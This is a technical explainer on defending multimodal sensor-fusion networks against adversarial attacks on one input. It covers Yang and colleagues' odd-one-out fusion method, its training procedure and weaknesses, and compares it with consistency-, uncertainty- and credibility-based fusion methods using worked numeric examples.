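f(x) = h( g₁(x₁), …, gₖ(xₖ) )

Yang and colleagues freeze the encoders, so further training doesn't change their weights, and replace the part of h that combines the embeddings. An attacker can still push the camera embedding far from where it should be as easily as before, so the defence depends entirely on what the later layers do with it.

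The odd-one-out network o can be as small as two fully connected layers. Its training loss for one sample is

−[ log o(z)ₖ₊₁ + log o(z₁*, z₋₁)₁ + … + log o(zₖ*, z₋ₖ)ₖ ]

Here z is the clean embeddings, zᵢ* is the embedding of stream i after an attack, and z₋ᵢ is the other embeddings, which stay clean. The first term is small when the network gives "none" a high probability on clean data, and each later term is small when it gives modality i a high probability after an attack on that modality. With three modalities, a network that always gives each of the four answers a probability of 25% has a loss of 4 × ln 4, or about 5.5. A network that always gives the right answer a probability of 85% has a loss of about 0.65.

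This loss makes the network quick to signal an attack, because three of its four terms involve one. Suppose a well-calibrated network receives ambiguous embeddings and outputs 50% for "none", which is correct for the training mix. If an attacker tampers with only one real input in a thousand, the correct probability of an attack given those same embeddings is about 1 in 3,000. False alarms do little harm when the other modalities suffice, as on KITTI. On EPIC-Kitchens, wrongly discarding a modality lowers action accuracy by roughly 5 to 8 points, judging by the networks that use only two modalities.

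The new fusion layer contains k + 1 small networks, the fusion experts. Expert i reads every embedding except that of modality i, and the last expert reads them all:

eᵢ(z) = NN(z₋ᵢ) for i = 1, …, k, and eₖ₊₁(z) = NN(z)

NN stands for a shallow neural network, with separate weights for each expert. The layer's output is the sum of the experts' outputs, weighted by the odd-one-out probabilities:

z_output = o(z)₁e₁(z) + … + o(z)ₖ₊₁eₖ₊₁(z)

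In the truck example, let the camera be modality 1, the LiDAR modality 2 and the microphone modality 3. If all three agree, most of the weight should go to expert 4, which uses all of them. If an attacker makes the camera embedding look like an empty road, most of the weight should go to expert 1, which uses only the LiDAR and microphone. While expert 1 has all of the weight, changing the camera image cannot alter the output, and the network performs about as well as one that never had a camera.

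The weighted sum comes from the mixture-of-experts layer of Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. To make language models larger without increasing computation, they gave a layer up to thousands of experts and used a small gating network to choose a few for each input. All their experts receive the same input and specialise during training. They found that the gate tended to keep choosing the same few experts, which then trained faster and were chosen even more often, so they added a loss to spread inputs more evenly across the experts. The odd-one-out design is less exposed to this problem because the trainer knows which expert is correct for each training example, and the loss trains the gate to choose it.

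Some embeddings are grids instead of lists of numbers. On KITTI, the camera image, the LiDAR depth map and the stereo depth map share one image plane, so a given cell covers the same part of the scene in all three. For these grids, Yang and colleagues build the odd-one-out network and the experts from 1×1 convolutions, which apply the same small network to each cell separately, so every cell gets its own four probabilities. If the truck has a sticker on it, the layer could ignore the camera around the truck and still use it for the rest of the road. The same construction works along the time axis for sound and video.

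It is less clear whether the network learns to exclude a modality in just one part of the image. It trains only on attacks that change the whole image, so the correct answer is the same in every cell. A 1×1 filter also can't use information from neighbouring cells, except for what the encoders have already mixed into each cell's features.

### One training step

The trainer begins with the pretrained network, inserts the odd-one-out network and the experts, and repeats the following procedure.

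1. Draw a sample x with its correct answer y, and set two running totals, the odd-one-out loss and the task loss, to zero.
2. Run the frozen encoders to get the clean embeddings z₁, …, zₖ.
3. Run the odd-one-out network on them and add −log o(z)ₖ₊₁ to the odd-one-out loss. The right answer here is "none".
4. Run the fusion layer and the layers after it, compare the result with y, and add the error to the task loss.
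5. Attack modality 1. Search for the perturbation δ⁽¹⁾ within the size limit that most increases the task error of the complete defended network as it currently stands.
6. Encode the attacked stream to get z₁* = g₁(x₁ + δ⁽¹⁾), and keep the other embeddings from step 2.
7. Add −log o(z₁*, z₋₁)₁ to the odd-one-out loss. The right answer is now "modality 1".
8. Run the fusion layer on the attacked set of embeddings and add the error to the task loss. The target is still y.
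9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 for each of the other modalities.
10. Add the two totals and use the gradient of the sum to update o and h. Leave the encoders alone.

The attack in step 5 targets the defended network, including the odd-one-out network. Undetected perturbations do more damage, so the attack tends to find them, and the next update trains the network to resist them. But because the attack maximises only the task error, it does not favour perturbations that mislead the odd-one-out network without changing the final answer.

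The task loss also trains the odd-one-out network, because the network's probabilities multiply the experts' outputs. The task loss and the odd-one-out loss mostly push the network in the same direction, but not always. If the microphone hardly matters for recognising a truck, an attack on it barely changes the task loss whatever the weights are, so only the odd-one-out loss trains the network to flag the microphone.

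Later work suggests that attacking every modality in turn before each update is wise. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that adversarially training camera-LiDAR detectors on one sensor made them less robust to attacks on the other, and often to attacks on the same sensor as well.

The procedure is expensive to run. With three modalities and ten steps of PGD for each, the trainer makes 30 forward and backward passes to find the attacks for a single update. Freezing the encoders does not avoid this, because the gradient still has to travel back through the attacked encoder to reach the pixels. The saving is in how much of the network has to learn from attacked data. Yang and colleagues give these sizes, in millions of parameters:

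| Task | Frozen encoders | Trained fusion network | Share trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 201.1 | 6.8 | 3.3% |
| CMU-MOSI | 253.4 | 12.3 | 4.6% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 30.8 | 57.9 | 65.3% |

The paper describes the method as far lighter than adversarial training of the whole network, citing the 3.3% figure on KITTI. On EPIC-Kitchens, the fusion network is nearly twice as large as the three encoders combined, so freezing the encoders reduces the number of trained parameters by only about a third.

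To test whether the experts and the training on attacked data would be enough without detection, Yang and colleagues replaced the trained odd-one-out network with a random one. On EPIC-Kitchens, action accuracy fell to 0.0% under an attack on any modality. On KITTI, average precision for cars fell to 17.9 under an attack on the RGB image, 1.8 on LiDAR depth and 1.1 on stereo depth, about as low as with no defence. On those two tasks, nearly all of the protection depends on the correct weights.

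The results differ on CMU-MOSI, where the trained network had higher binary accuracy than the random one under attacks on text (66.1% against 63.0%) and video (69.9% against 61.7%), but slightly lower accuracy under an attack on audio (73.2% against 74.5%). Plain concatenation without any defence scored only 39.5% under the text attack. The random network achieved most of the improvement over that score without being able to tell which modality was under attack, most likely because the fusion layers were trained on attacked examples.

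### What 15% of the weight can do

Yang and colleagues write that the defended network will "only allow information from the unperturbed modalities to pass through". Strictly, this would require the weights on all other experts to be zero, and the probabilities from a standard softmax output never reach zero. Suppose that the attacker controls the camera and the odd-one-out network outputs

(0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05).

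It has found the right culprit with high confidence. But experts 2, 3 and 4 all read the camera embedding, and together they keep 15% of the weight. Take one number in the fused output where positive values favour "truck". If the clean expert outputs +1 and the attacker drives the other three to −M, the layer's output is

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × M

The sign flips once M exceeds 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. At M = 20, the output is −2.15. Even if the attacker drives only one of the three experts to −20 and the other two stay at +1, the result is 0.85 + 0.10 − 1.00 = −0.05, which is just negative enough to miss the truck. In general, if the clean expert has weight p, the others need to be p / (1 − p) times as large to cancel it. That factor is 2 for the mean of three modalities, 5.7 here, and 99 when the odd-one-out network assigns the clean expert a weight of 0.99.

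Soft weighting therefore makes an attack harder but does not limit the damage. It is still better than the fixed weighted sums that Blanchard and colleagues proved defenceless, because its weights change in response to the attack. An embedding extreme enough to make three experts output −20 will probably also look more suspicious. If the weight on those experts drops from 15% to 1% as M rises from 5 to 20, their combined contribution shrinks from 0.75 to 0.20, and the larger attack does less harm. The attacker's best choice is then a moderate distortion that leaves the odd-one-out network uncertain.

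Training can also reduce the leak directly, because when a large output from experts 2 to 4 causes an error in step 8, the update can reduce that output or move weight away from it. When Yang and colleagues attacked embeddings directly on EPIC-Kitchens, with a perturbation limit of 3, the defended network kept between two thirds and three quarters of its clean action accuracy. This suggests that the leak is modest for bounded perturbations of the embedding, but it doesn't establish a limit for larger ones.

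The alternative is hard exclusion, which uses only the expert with the highest probability. In the example, the output is then exactly +1 whether M is 5 or 5,000. Shazeer and colleagues generalize this by keeping the few highest gate values and setting the rest to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. To exclude an attacked modality completely, the layer has to keep a single expert. If it kept two in the example, the weights would be about 94% and 6%, and an attacked output 17 times as large as the clean one would still cancel it.

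When detection fails by a small margin, hard exclusion does worse than soft weighting, but only if the distortion is weak. Suppose the camera is under attack and the odd-one-out network outputs (0.40, 0.41, 0.10, 0.09). A hard layer picks expert 2, which excludes the clean LiDAR data and uses only the attacked camera and the microphone. Soft weighting gives the clean expert 40% of the weight, which is enough only if the attacked experts' outputs are small (here, M has to stay below about 0.67).

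Shazeer and colleagues mention "theoretically scary discontinuities" in their sparse gate but found they caused no problems in practice. Their inputs were ordinary text, though, and an attacker would search for inputs where the gate switches experts.

Hard selection would also complicate training and testing. If the layer keeps one expert at a fixed weight of 1, the task loss gives the selector no gradient. The odd-one-out network could still be trained with its own loss, or a designer could train with soft weights and switch to hard selection afterwards. But PGD on the task loss would also lack a gradient through the selector, much as it does with a median, so a fair test would also attack the selector directly by searching for perturbations that make it identify the wrong modality as the odd one out. Yang and colleagues report results only for soft weights, so the comparison between soft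 and hard selection remains theoretical.

### Why the encoders have to be separate

Expert 1 is safe from an attack on the camera only if none of its input features depend on the camera. Separate encoders guarantee this. In an early-fusion network, the first layers mix the raw inputs, so every later feature may contain some of the attacked stream, and no later layer can exclude it. A designer could still use early fusion by training k + 1 complete networks, each on a different subset of the raw inputs, but this would replace k encoders and a few shallow experts with k + 1 large networks.

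Yang and colleagues' second reason for avoiding early fusion was that it was much less robust in their preliminary experiments, even without a defence. The clearest evidence is their UCF-101 test, in which they attacked one of several frames from a video clip. The table gives top-one accuracy in percent for two to five frames.

| Frames | Early fusion, clean → attacked | Late fusion, clean → attacked |
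|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7 → 16.3 | 72.4 → 46.9 |
| 3 | 70.2 → 20.8 | 73.0 → 62.0 |
| 4 | 68.3 → 20.0 | 74.0 → 66.7 |
| 5 | 70.9 → 22.5 | 73.5 → 67.0 |

A similar gap appeared on CMU-MOSI, where a transformer that fused video, audio and text early fell to 15.9% binary accuracy under an attack on audio, compared with 56.9% for late fusion.

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. Without adversarial training, their early-fusion camera-LiDAR detectors were more robust than their late-fusion ones. The advantage was clear when the attacker could change the entire image but nearly negligible otherwise. After adversarial training, the two types performed about equally well.

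Three of the same four researchers had earlier found late fusion more robust. In *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*, Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik (2020) trained small classifiers on 306 KITTI samples to decide whether there was a car in the lane ahead, then placed optimised stickers on the cars in the images. Early fusion was as easy to fool as a camera-only network, or easier, depending on the image encoder, while late fusion was clearly harder to fool. Attacks on the LiDAR data had almost no effect on either. Since the ranking reversed within one research group when the task, data and networks changed, it is probably not a general property of early or late fusion.

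The two sides also use "late" fusion to mean different things. In the UCF-101 test, it means averaging finished outputs, which caps the attacked frame's share at one half with two frames and one fifth with five. Accuracy under attack rises from 46.9% with two frames to 67.0% with five. This dilution does not fully explain late fusion's advantage, because it led by 30 points even with two frames. In the detectors of Wang and colleagues, "late" fusion means joining two sets of features and letting trained layers weigh them, which is much closer to the concatenation fusion that collapsed on all three tasks of the main 2021 experiment.

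Early fusion also means something different in the two tests. Wang and colleagues add depth as extra channels of the camera image, so the first filter takes input from both sensors at the same pixel. In the UCF-101 test, the frames lie side by side in one large image, and the first filters mostly cover one frame at a time. The inputs are hardly comparable either. Any clean frame of a clip can stand in for the attacked one, whereas a camera and a LiDAR scanner differ, and the detectors relied on them unequally. On clean KITTI data, the camera alone reached a mean average precision of 0.441 and the depth map alone 0.323.

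That imbalance can make a fused network look robust simply because it makes little use of the attacked modality. When Wang and colleagues repeated their detection experiments on KITTI, early fusion was extremely robust to attacks on the LiDAR data, and they suspected that the detector was using that data even less than before. If a network doesn't use its LiDAR data at all, attacks on that data can't affect its output, but the data also can't help when the camera is attacked.

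This dispute matters less for the odd-one-out design because it mostly concerns networks without adversarial training, and the odd-one-out fusion layer is always trained adversarially. The design uses separate encoders so that the network can leave a modality out.

Recent work on larger models shows the same trade-off. *FusionAudit* (2026) attacked the image input of 18 multimodal models, including vision-language models such as Qwen-VL-Chat, and sorted them into three levels by how deeply they fuse images with other inputs. Attacks succeeded less often on models with deeper fusion, which agrees with the 2022 result of Wang and colleagues, but the successful attacks were harder to undo. Restoring the early layers to their clean state reversed 92.2% of the changed answers in models that only align image features with the language model, but only 25.6% in deep-fusion models, apparently because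 image features enter again at later layers. This repair requires the clean image, so it is a diagnostic and not a defence, but the result indicates that deep fusion leaves no single point at which a fusion layer could exclude a corrupted image.

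## How else can a network measure which modality disagrees?

Training an odd-one-out network requires generating new attacks on every modality before each update. Several research groups use less computation by setting fusion weights from a quantity the network can measure on any sample, such as how closely the camera's prediction matches the predictions from the other sensors. They designed these methods mostly to handle missing scans, fog and faulty sensors rather than attacks.

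The available measures use either a modality's confidence or its agreement with the other modalities. Confidence is how strongly a modality's own output favours one answer, and an attacker who controls only the camera can raise the camera's confidence directly. Agreement is harder to fake because it also depends on the LiDAR and the microphone, which that attacker can't alter.

### Averaging each modality's agreement with the others

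Tong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLoE*, use agreement to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. A hospital can take four types of scan of the same brain, but some are often missing. For each available scan type m, the network makes a separate prediction p⁽ᵐ⁾, a map of class probabilities over the image. It compares two such maps by their cosine similarity:

S(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is 1 if the maps are identical. It can't fall below 0, because probabilities are never negative. The consistency score uₘ of modality m is the average of S(p⁽ᵐ⁾, p⁽ʲ⁾) over all the other available modalities j. A small gating network converts each score into a number gₘ, and a softmax turns these numbers into fusion weights:

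wₘ = exp(gₘ) / ( exp(g₁) + … + exp(gₖ) )

The fused features are the sum of the modalities' features, each multiplied by its weight.

In the truck example, suppose an attacker has made the camera's prediction look like an empty road, and the similarities are as follows.

| | Camera | LiDAR | Microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LiDAR | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Microphone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |

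The camera's score is (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25, the LiDAR's is (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55, and the microphone's is (0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.60. The camera has the lowest score, so it is the odd one out, although it also lowers the scores of the two clean modalities.

If the gating network passed these scores on unchanged, the weights would be 26.5% for the camera, 35.8% for the LiDAR and 37.7% for the microphone. The attacked camera would get only slightly less than the third it would get from plain averaging. Even in the clearest possible case, where the camera has zero similarity to two modalities that agree perfectly, its weight would be 1 / (1 + 2e^0.5), or 23.3%.

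Multiplying the scores by 10 before the softmax lowers the camera's weight to 1.8%. But it also splits the two clean modalities into 37.1% and 61.1%, because their scores differ by just 0.05. How steeply the weights respond to the scores therefore matters as much as the scores themselves. Tong and colleagues let the gating network learn this steepness from untampered brain scans, so training does not specifically encourage the steep response that an attack would require.

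A single score for a whole image can also miss a local disagreement. If two maps each give a definite answer for 1,000 cells and differ only in the 20 that contain a truck, their cosine similarity is still 0.98. Tumours pose the same problem because most of a brain scan is background. Tong and colleagues therefore compute a second score on maps that give more weight to regions likely to matter. However, the network estimates those regions from the averaged early features of all available modalities, and an attacked modality would contribute to that average.

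Tong and colleagues also add a penalty for disagreement to the training loss, which pushes the separate predictions closer together. This should reduce disagreement on clean data, but it could make a modality's prediction less sensitive to information found only in that modality.

Tests of the method used 369 cases from the BraTS 2020 dataset and all 15 possible combinations of available scans. The average Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 100, was 88.09 for the whole tumour, compared with 87.54 for the best earlier method. For the enhancing part of the tumour, the scores were 65.06 and 65.00. On 60 cases from African clinics with lower-quality scanners, the average improvement over an older method, RFNet, was 11.33%. These tests are weak evidence of how the method handles a scan that is present but wrong, because they removed scans without falsifying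 any, and the network had information about which ones were missing.

### Measuring how far features spread

Mohammed, Ibrahim and Omar (2025), in *FDSNet*, compare features instead of predictions. Their driving network converts camera, LiDAR and radar features into a grid that shows the surroundings from above, so that a given cell covers the same patch of ground for every sensor. If fₘ is the feature vector of sensor m in one cell and μ is the average over all M sensors, the feature disagreement score for that cell is

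FDS = ( ‖f₁ − μ‖² + … + ‖f_M − μ‖² ) / M

The network averages this score over the whole grid. If the result is below a threshold of 0.5, it averages the sensors' features, which is mid fusion with equal weights. Otherwise it switches to late fusion and weights each sensor's detections Dₘ by their confidence γₘ, a number between 0 and 1:

D = (γ₁D₁ + … + γ_M D_M) / (γ₁ + … + γ_M)

The individual terms ‖fₘ − μ‖² would show which of three sensors is farthest from the average, but the method uses only their sum. Once it finds a disagreement, it weights each sensor by its own confidence, which an attacker can raise. Suppose the attacked camera gives the truck a probability of 0.01 with a confidence of 0.99, the LiDAR gives it 0.8 with a confidence of 0.7, and the radar gives it 0.7 with a confidence of 0.6. The weighted average is 0.43, so a car that requires at least 0.5 misses the truck. It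 would have detected the truck with a plain average, which is 0.503.

An attack on one object may not trigger the switch, because the score is averaged over the whole grid. The grid covers 100 by 100 metres, and a truck of 8 by 2.5 metres fills 0.2% of it. To raise the overall score from 0.3 to 0.5, the score in the truck's cells would have to rise by 100. Mohammed and colleagues see the averaging as an advantage because it keeps isolated noise from affecting the decision, but it can also hide a printed patch on one truck.

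The experiments used nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, with no attacks or added noise. With all three sensors, mean average precision was 73.2 using only mid fusion, 74.3 using only late fusion and 75.9 when switching between the two. Choosing the fusion stage by disagreement therefore seems to help in ordinary driving, where much of the disagreement probably comes from imperfect alignment between sensors.

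### Confidence and distance from the training data

Lou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, weigh camera and LiDAR detections by how uncertain each detector is. They run a detector several times on the same input with randomly chosen units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and average the class probabilities. If s_c is the average probability of class c, the classification uncertainty is the entropy

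u = −( s₁ log s₁ + … + s_C log s_C )

Uncertainty about an object's position can be measured by how much its bounding box varies between runs. The Uncertainty-Encoded Mixture-of-Experts (UMoE) module uses a small network for each sensor to process the detections along with their uncertainty scores. A gating network then combines the results and assigns each detection a new confidence score before fusion.

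Entropy is a good warning signal when interference makes a detector less confident, but it can make a false detection look far more reliable than a real one. With two classes, a genuine LiDAR detection with a probability of 70% has an entropy of 0.61. If an attacker creates a phantom car in the camera image and raises its probability to 99%, its entropy is only 0.06.

Lou and colleagues also compute a ratio that compares each detection with the correct detections in a validation set. The ratio reduces trust in a detection with unusually high entropy or an unusually low class probability. A phantom with very low entropy and a very high probability gets the maximum ratio of 1.

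Attacks don't necessarily produce such confident errors. When Lou and colleagues perturbed camera images from KITTI, uncertainty scores generally rose, especially for false detections, which also had much higher scores than correct ones. UMoE improved on the best comparable fusion detectors by at most 3.17% under adversarial attack, 5.40% when the attack blinded a sensor and 10.67% in extreme weather. Its stated aim was robustness under conditions that the training data covered. An attacker who knew about the uncertainty scores could search for perturbations that keep them low, although these would have to work despite the random switching of units.

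The scores have practical problems even without an attacker. A camera detector outputs two-dimensional boxes and a LiDAR detector outputs three-dimensional ones, so their variances are on different scales. In dense fog, the position uncertainty of false camera detections increased significantly, while that of false LiDAR detections fell slightly. A designer therefore can't simply trust whichever sensor has the lower score, so UMoE learns to interpret the scores.

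Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRUISE*, start from a different question, namely whether a sensor's features resemble anything in the training data. They store a small, varied pool of training features for each sensor. For a new sample, the initial uncertainty of sensor m at grid position (i, j) is the distance from its feature vector v to the nearest stored vector p at the same position:

Q = min over p in the pool of ‖v_ij − p_ij‖

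This can catch a confident error, because an attack that pushes the camera embedding into a region no clean image reaches makes the distance large, whatever probability the classifier outputs. But Wang, Xu and colleagues point out that a good picture of an unfamiliar scene can also be far from the pool. They therefore pass the distances to a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which uses the scene's context to map unreliable regions more finely. A fusion module then adjusts each sensor's contribution, taking dependencies between sensors into account.

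Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the vision-language model may introduce errors, because such models can be overconfident. Their reported gains are for corrupted sensor data. Their method beat the strongest rival uncertainty methods by 2.99% in average precision on one detection dataset, and by 4.25% and 1.56% on two datasets for labelling every pixel. An attacker who made the camera embedding resemble an ordinary empty road would be harder to catch, because the pool probably includes clean images of empty roads.

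### Credibility can reward the modality that disagrees

Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits*, give a precise definition of credibility. Each modality has its own classifier, and a probabilistic circuit models how the classifiers' outputs and the correct answer occur together. A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products built so that it can compute exact probabilities quickly, even when some of its inputs are missing. The credibility of modality j is the difference that leaving it out makes to the prediction:

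Cⱼ = δ( P(Y | all modalities) ‖ P(Y | all except j) )

Here Y is the answer and δ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Dividing each Cⱼ by the sum of all the Cⱼ gives relative credibilities that add up to 1, which one version of the method uses as fusion weights.

This definition of credibility measures influence, which makes sense for noisy sources. If noise turns the microphone recording into a meaningless hiss, leaving the recording out changes little, so its credibility is low. Sidheekh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a modality's average credibility has a lower bound that rises as its output becomes easier to predict from the other modalities' outputs.

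However, an attacked modality can have a lot of influence. Suppose the circuit gives "truck" a probability of 0.3 with all three modalities, 0.95 without the attacked camera, and 0.2 without the LiDAR or without the microphone. The camera changed the answer, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence is 1.50, compared with 0.03 for each of the others, and it receives 96% of the weight.

A well-trained circuit might instead detect the odd combination of outputs and make little use of the camera, so the camera's credibility would be low. The circuit's prediction would then already be right, and Sidheekh and colleagues offer a second version that uses it directly. They designed both versions for noisy sources and report accuracy competitive with the best existing methods. The weighted version looks risky if an attacker controls one modality, unless something else limits the weights.

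Sidheekh and colleagues consider an older approach, discounting factors, too simple to capture complex dependencies between sources. In Dempster-Shafer evidence theory, a source can assign part of its belief to "unknown" as well as to specific answers. If a source has reliability r, discounting multiplies its belief in each specific answer by r and moves the remainder to "unknown".

Suppose the attacked camera assigns 0.9 to "empty road" and 0.1 to "unknown", while the LiDAR assigns 0.7 to "truck" and 0.3 to "unknown". Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' beliefs, drops the products of contradictory beliefs and rescales the rest, which gives 0.73 for "empty road" and 0.19 for "truck". If the camera has a reliability of 0.3, its belief in "empty road" falls to 0.27 before the combination, and the result is 0.63 for "truck" and 0.10 for "empty road".

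One way to estimate each source's reliability is to measure how much it conflicts with the others. The conflict between the camera and the LiDAR is the product of their contradictory beliefs, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the microphone assigns 0.6 to "truck" and 0.4 to "unknown", its conflict with the camera is 0.54 and its conflict with the LiDAR is 0. The camera's average conflict is then about 0.59, compared with 0.32 for the LiDAR and 0.27 for the microphone, so the network could discount the camera most. An advantage over cosine similarity is that a microphone that picks up no useful sound can assign most of its belief to "unknown" and cause little conflict. With only the camera and the LiDAR, though, the conflict is 0.63 for both, so it doesn't show which one to discount.

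### Two sensors disagree with each other equally

Any measure based on agreement alone treats two redundant sources symmetrically, so it cannot identify which one is corrupted. The cosine similarity of the camera to the LiDAR equals that of the LiDAR to the camera, so in the method of Tong and colleagues both have the same scores, and the gating network must give each a weight of one half. The feature disagreement score has the same limitation. If one feature is 1 and the other is 5, the average is 3 and both deviate by 2.

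In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five existing networks, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. They corrupted either the camera images or the radar points from nuScenes and left the other sensor's data clean. The camera corruptions included several kinds of blur and the distortion from an extra lens. The radar corruptions changed distances, added false points or removed real ones. None of these corruptions used gradients or knowledge of the networks.

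The table shows how the strongest Gaussian blur and the largest radar distance error affect four of the networks. Higher precision and lower depth error are better.

| Network and measure | Camera blur, clean → corrupted | Radar distance error, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, mean average precision | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.380 → 0.365 |
| CRN, mean average precision | 0.473 → 0.353 | 0.575 → 0.530 |
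| Cam&mmWave, average depth error | 2.04 → 10.53 | 2.04 → 2.31 |
| DORN, average depth error | 2.38 → 4.68 | 2.26 → 2.64 |

The clean scores differ between the two experiments for three of the networks, so relative changes are more informative than absolute ones. Camera blur reduced the precision of both detectors by about 25%, while the radar errors reduced it by 4% and 8%. Blur increased Cam&mmWave's depth error roughly fivefold, and radar errors increased it by 13%. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's precision only from 0.575 to 0.559.

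Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks use radar. The detectors usually find candidate objects in the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match them. They also give less weight to radar points with low confidence. This is a consistency check that always treats the camera as correct. It removes false radar points, but if the camera misses a truck, the radar points on the truck may match no candidate and be discarded too. The detectors are also robust to radar errors partly because they make little use of radar.

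On the basis of these measurements, Zhou and colleagues propose a design that checks both sensors, but they have not built or tested it. One component compares the camera's estimate of an object's distance, d_c, with the radar's estimate, d_r:

e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r + a small constant)

where σ_c and σ_r are the uncertainties of the two estimates. If the camera puts an object at 60 metres with an uncertainty of 3, and the radar puts it at 20 metres with an uncertainty of 1, e is about 10. Swapping the two distances gives the same value. Zhou and colleagues conclude that disagreement alone shows that something is wrong, but not always which sensor is responsible.

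They suggest temporal prediction as an optional further cue. A model would take the fused view of the scene from earlier moments, account for the car's own movement and predict what the sensors should detect now. If the truck was 21 metres away a moment ago and the car is closing in by 1 metre per frame, the prediction is 20 metres. The radar reading matches this exactly, while the camera's is off by 40 metres, so the camera is more likely to be at fault. Past observations effectively become a third source of evidence. This source is not fully independent, since an attack that began earlier would already have affected the fused view the prediction depends on. A real truck that suddenly pulls out from a side road would also contradict the prediction.

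The proposed fusion gate receives each sensor's uncertainty, the level of agreement and, optionally, the differences from the prediction. Keeping these signals separate could make an attack harder. In the example, an attacker could hide the camera's disagreement by raising its uncertainty from 3 to 39, which would reduce e from 10 to 1. But the gate could then lower the camera's weight because of its high uncertainty. If the attacker keeps the uncertainty low, the disagreement remains visible. Whether a trained gate would use the signals this way is untested.

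### Clean sensors often disagree

A consistency score is useful only if an attack causes more disagreement than ordinary driving does. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured disagreement in ordinary driving. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the nuScenes validation set and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table gives their results in percent for several object types and four distances. The last column, calculated from the others, takes the objects that at least one detector found and gives the percentage that only one found.

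| Objects | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither | One detector only, among objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 45 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 32 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 | 37 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 55 |
| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 | 61 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 | 51 |
| 0–10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 25 |
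| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 42 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 53 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 54 |

The two detectors disagree about 31% of all objects even without an attack. The validation set has 6,019 frames with about 31 objects per frame, so an average frame has nearly ten disagreements. An alarm that went off whenever the camera and the LiDAR disagreed about an object would go off almost constantly. These figures include only missed objects, and false detections by one sensor would add more disagreements.

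Always trusting the LiDAR would not solve the problem. When only one detector finds an object, it is the LiDAR detector in 72% of cases, but for traffic cones it is the camera detector slightly more than half the time. Small objects reflect few laser pulses. Camera-only detections are most common at 10 to 30 metres, where the LiDAR points are sparser but the image is still sharp enough.

A designer could instead compare each disagreement with what is normal for that kind of object. Cao and colleagues found that for cars within 30 metres that have at least 50 LiDAR points, both detectors succeed in 89% of cases. Even for these cars, one disagreement is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose the detectors disagree in 11% of clean cases and 90% of attacked ones. If one car in 10,000 were under attack, a disagreement would raise the probability of an attack about eightfold, to roughly 1 in 1,200.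 A series of disagreements about the same car would be stronger evidence, but not as strong as multiplying the individual probabilities would suggest, because a dirty lens or an awkward viewing angle can affect many frames in a row.

Cao and colleagues built a map from their data of how reliable each sensor normally is at a given distance, direction and LiDAR point density. Four existing fusion detectors then used the map to weight the sensors. Mean average precision rose by 1.3, 1.1 and 0.4 points for three of the detectors, while the fourth's gain of 0.1 was not statistically significant. The map helped least where the detector already adapted its weights well.

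Such a map breaks the tie between two sensors using knowledge of when each one usually fails. It doesn't show whether the camera is currently under attack, and an attacker could choose a place where the map favours the camera. The exact rates also depend on the detectors. With weaker camera detectors, the proportions shifted, but the camera still found a larger share of the pedestrians the LiDAR missed than of the cars it missed. Anyone setting an alarm threshold for a fusion network with different encoders would therefore first need to measure that network's normal disagreement.

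## How large are the measured gains against an attacker who controls one input?

The odd-one-out network has been tested more directly than the other methods that compare modalities. Yang and colleagues attacked it on the same three tasks on which ordinary fusion had failed, using perturbations computed against the defended network. When one modality was attacked, the network kept at least half of its clean accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens and at least 93% of its clean precision for cars on KITTI. The gains on CMU-MOSI were smaller and seem to come largely from training on attacked data, whether or not the network can identify the attacked modality.

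### The attack, the baselines and the oracle

Yang and colleagues attacked the defended networks with the same settings as the undefended ones. They used ten steps of PGD on images, flow and sound, and replaced one word per sentence in text, prioritising the words that most influenced the prediction. They computed each attack with full knowledge of the defence, including the odd-one-out network.

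Yang and colleagues compared the defence with two earlier fusion methods. Latent ensembling, from Kim and Ghosh's 2019 paper, joins the embeddings, passes them through a linear network and trains alternately on clean data and data with one corrupted source. Information gating, which Jaekyum Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, multiplies each modality's features by a learned gate before joining them. Both methods were designed for noise and missing data, so Yang and colleagues retrained them on single-source adversarial perturbations. This makes the comparison fairer because all three networks learned from attacked examples, although only the odd-one-out network also learned from labels that identify the attacked modality.

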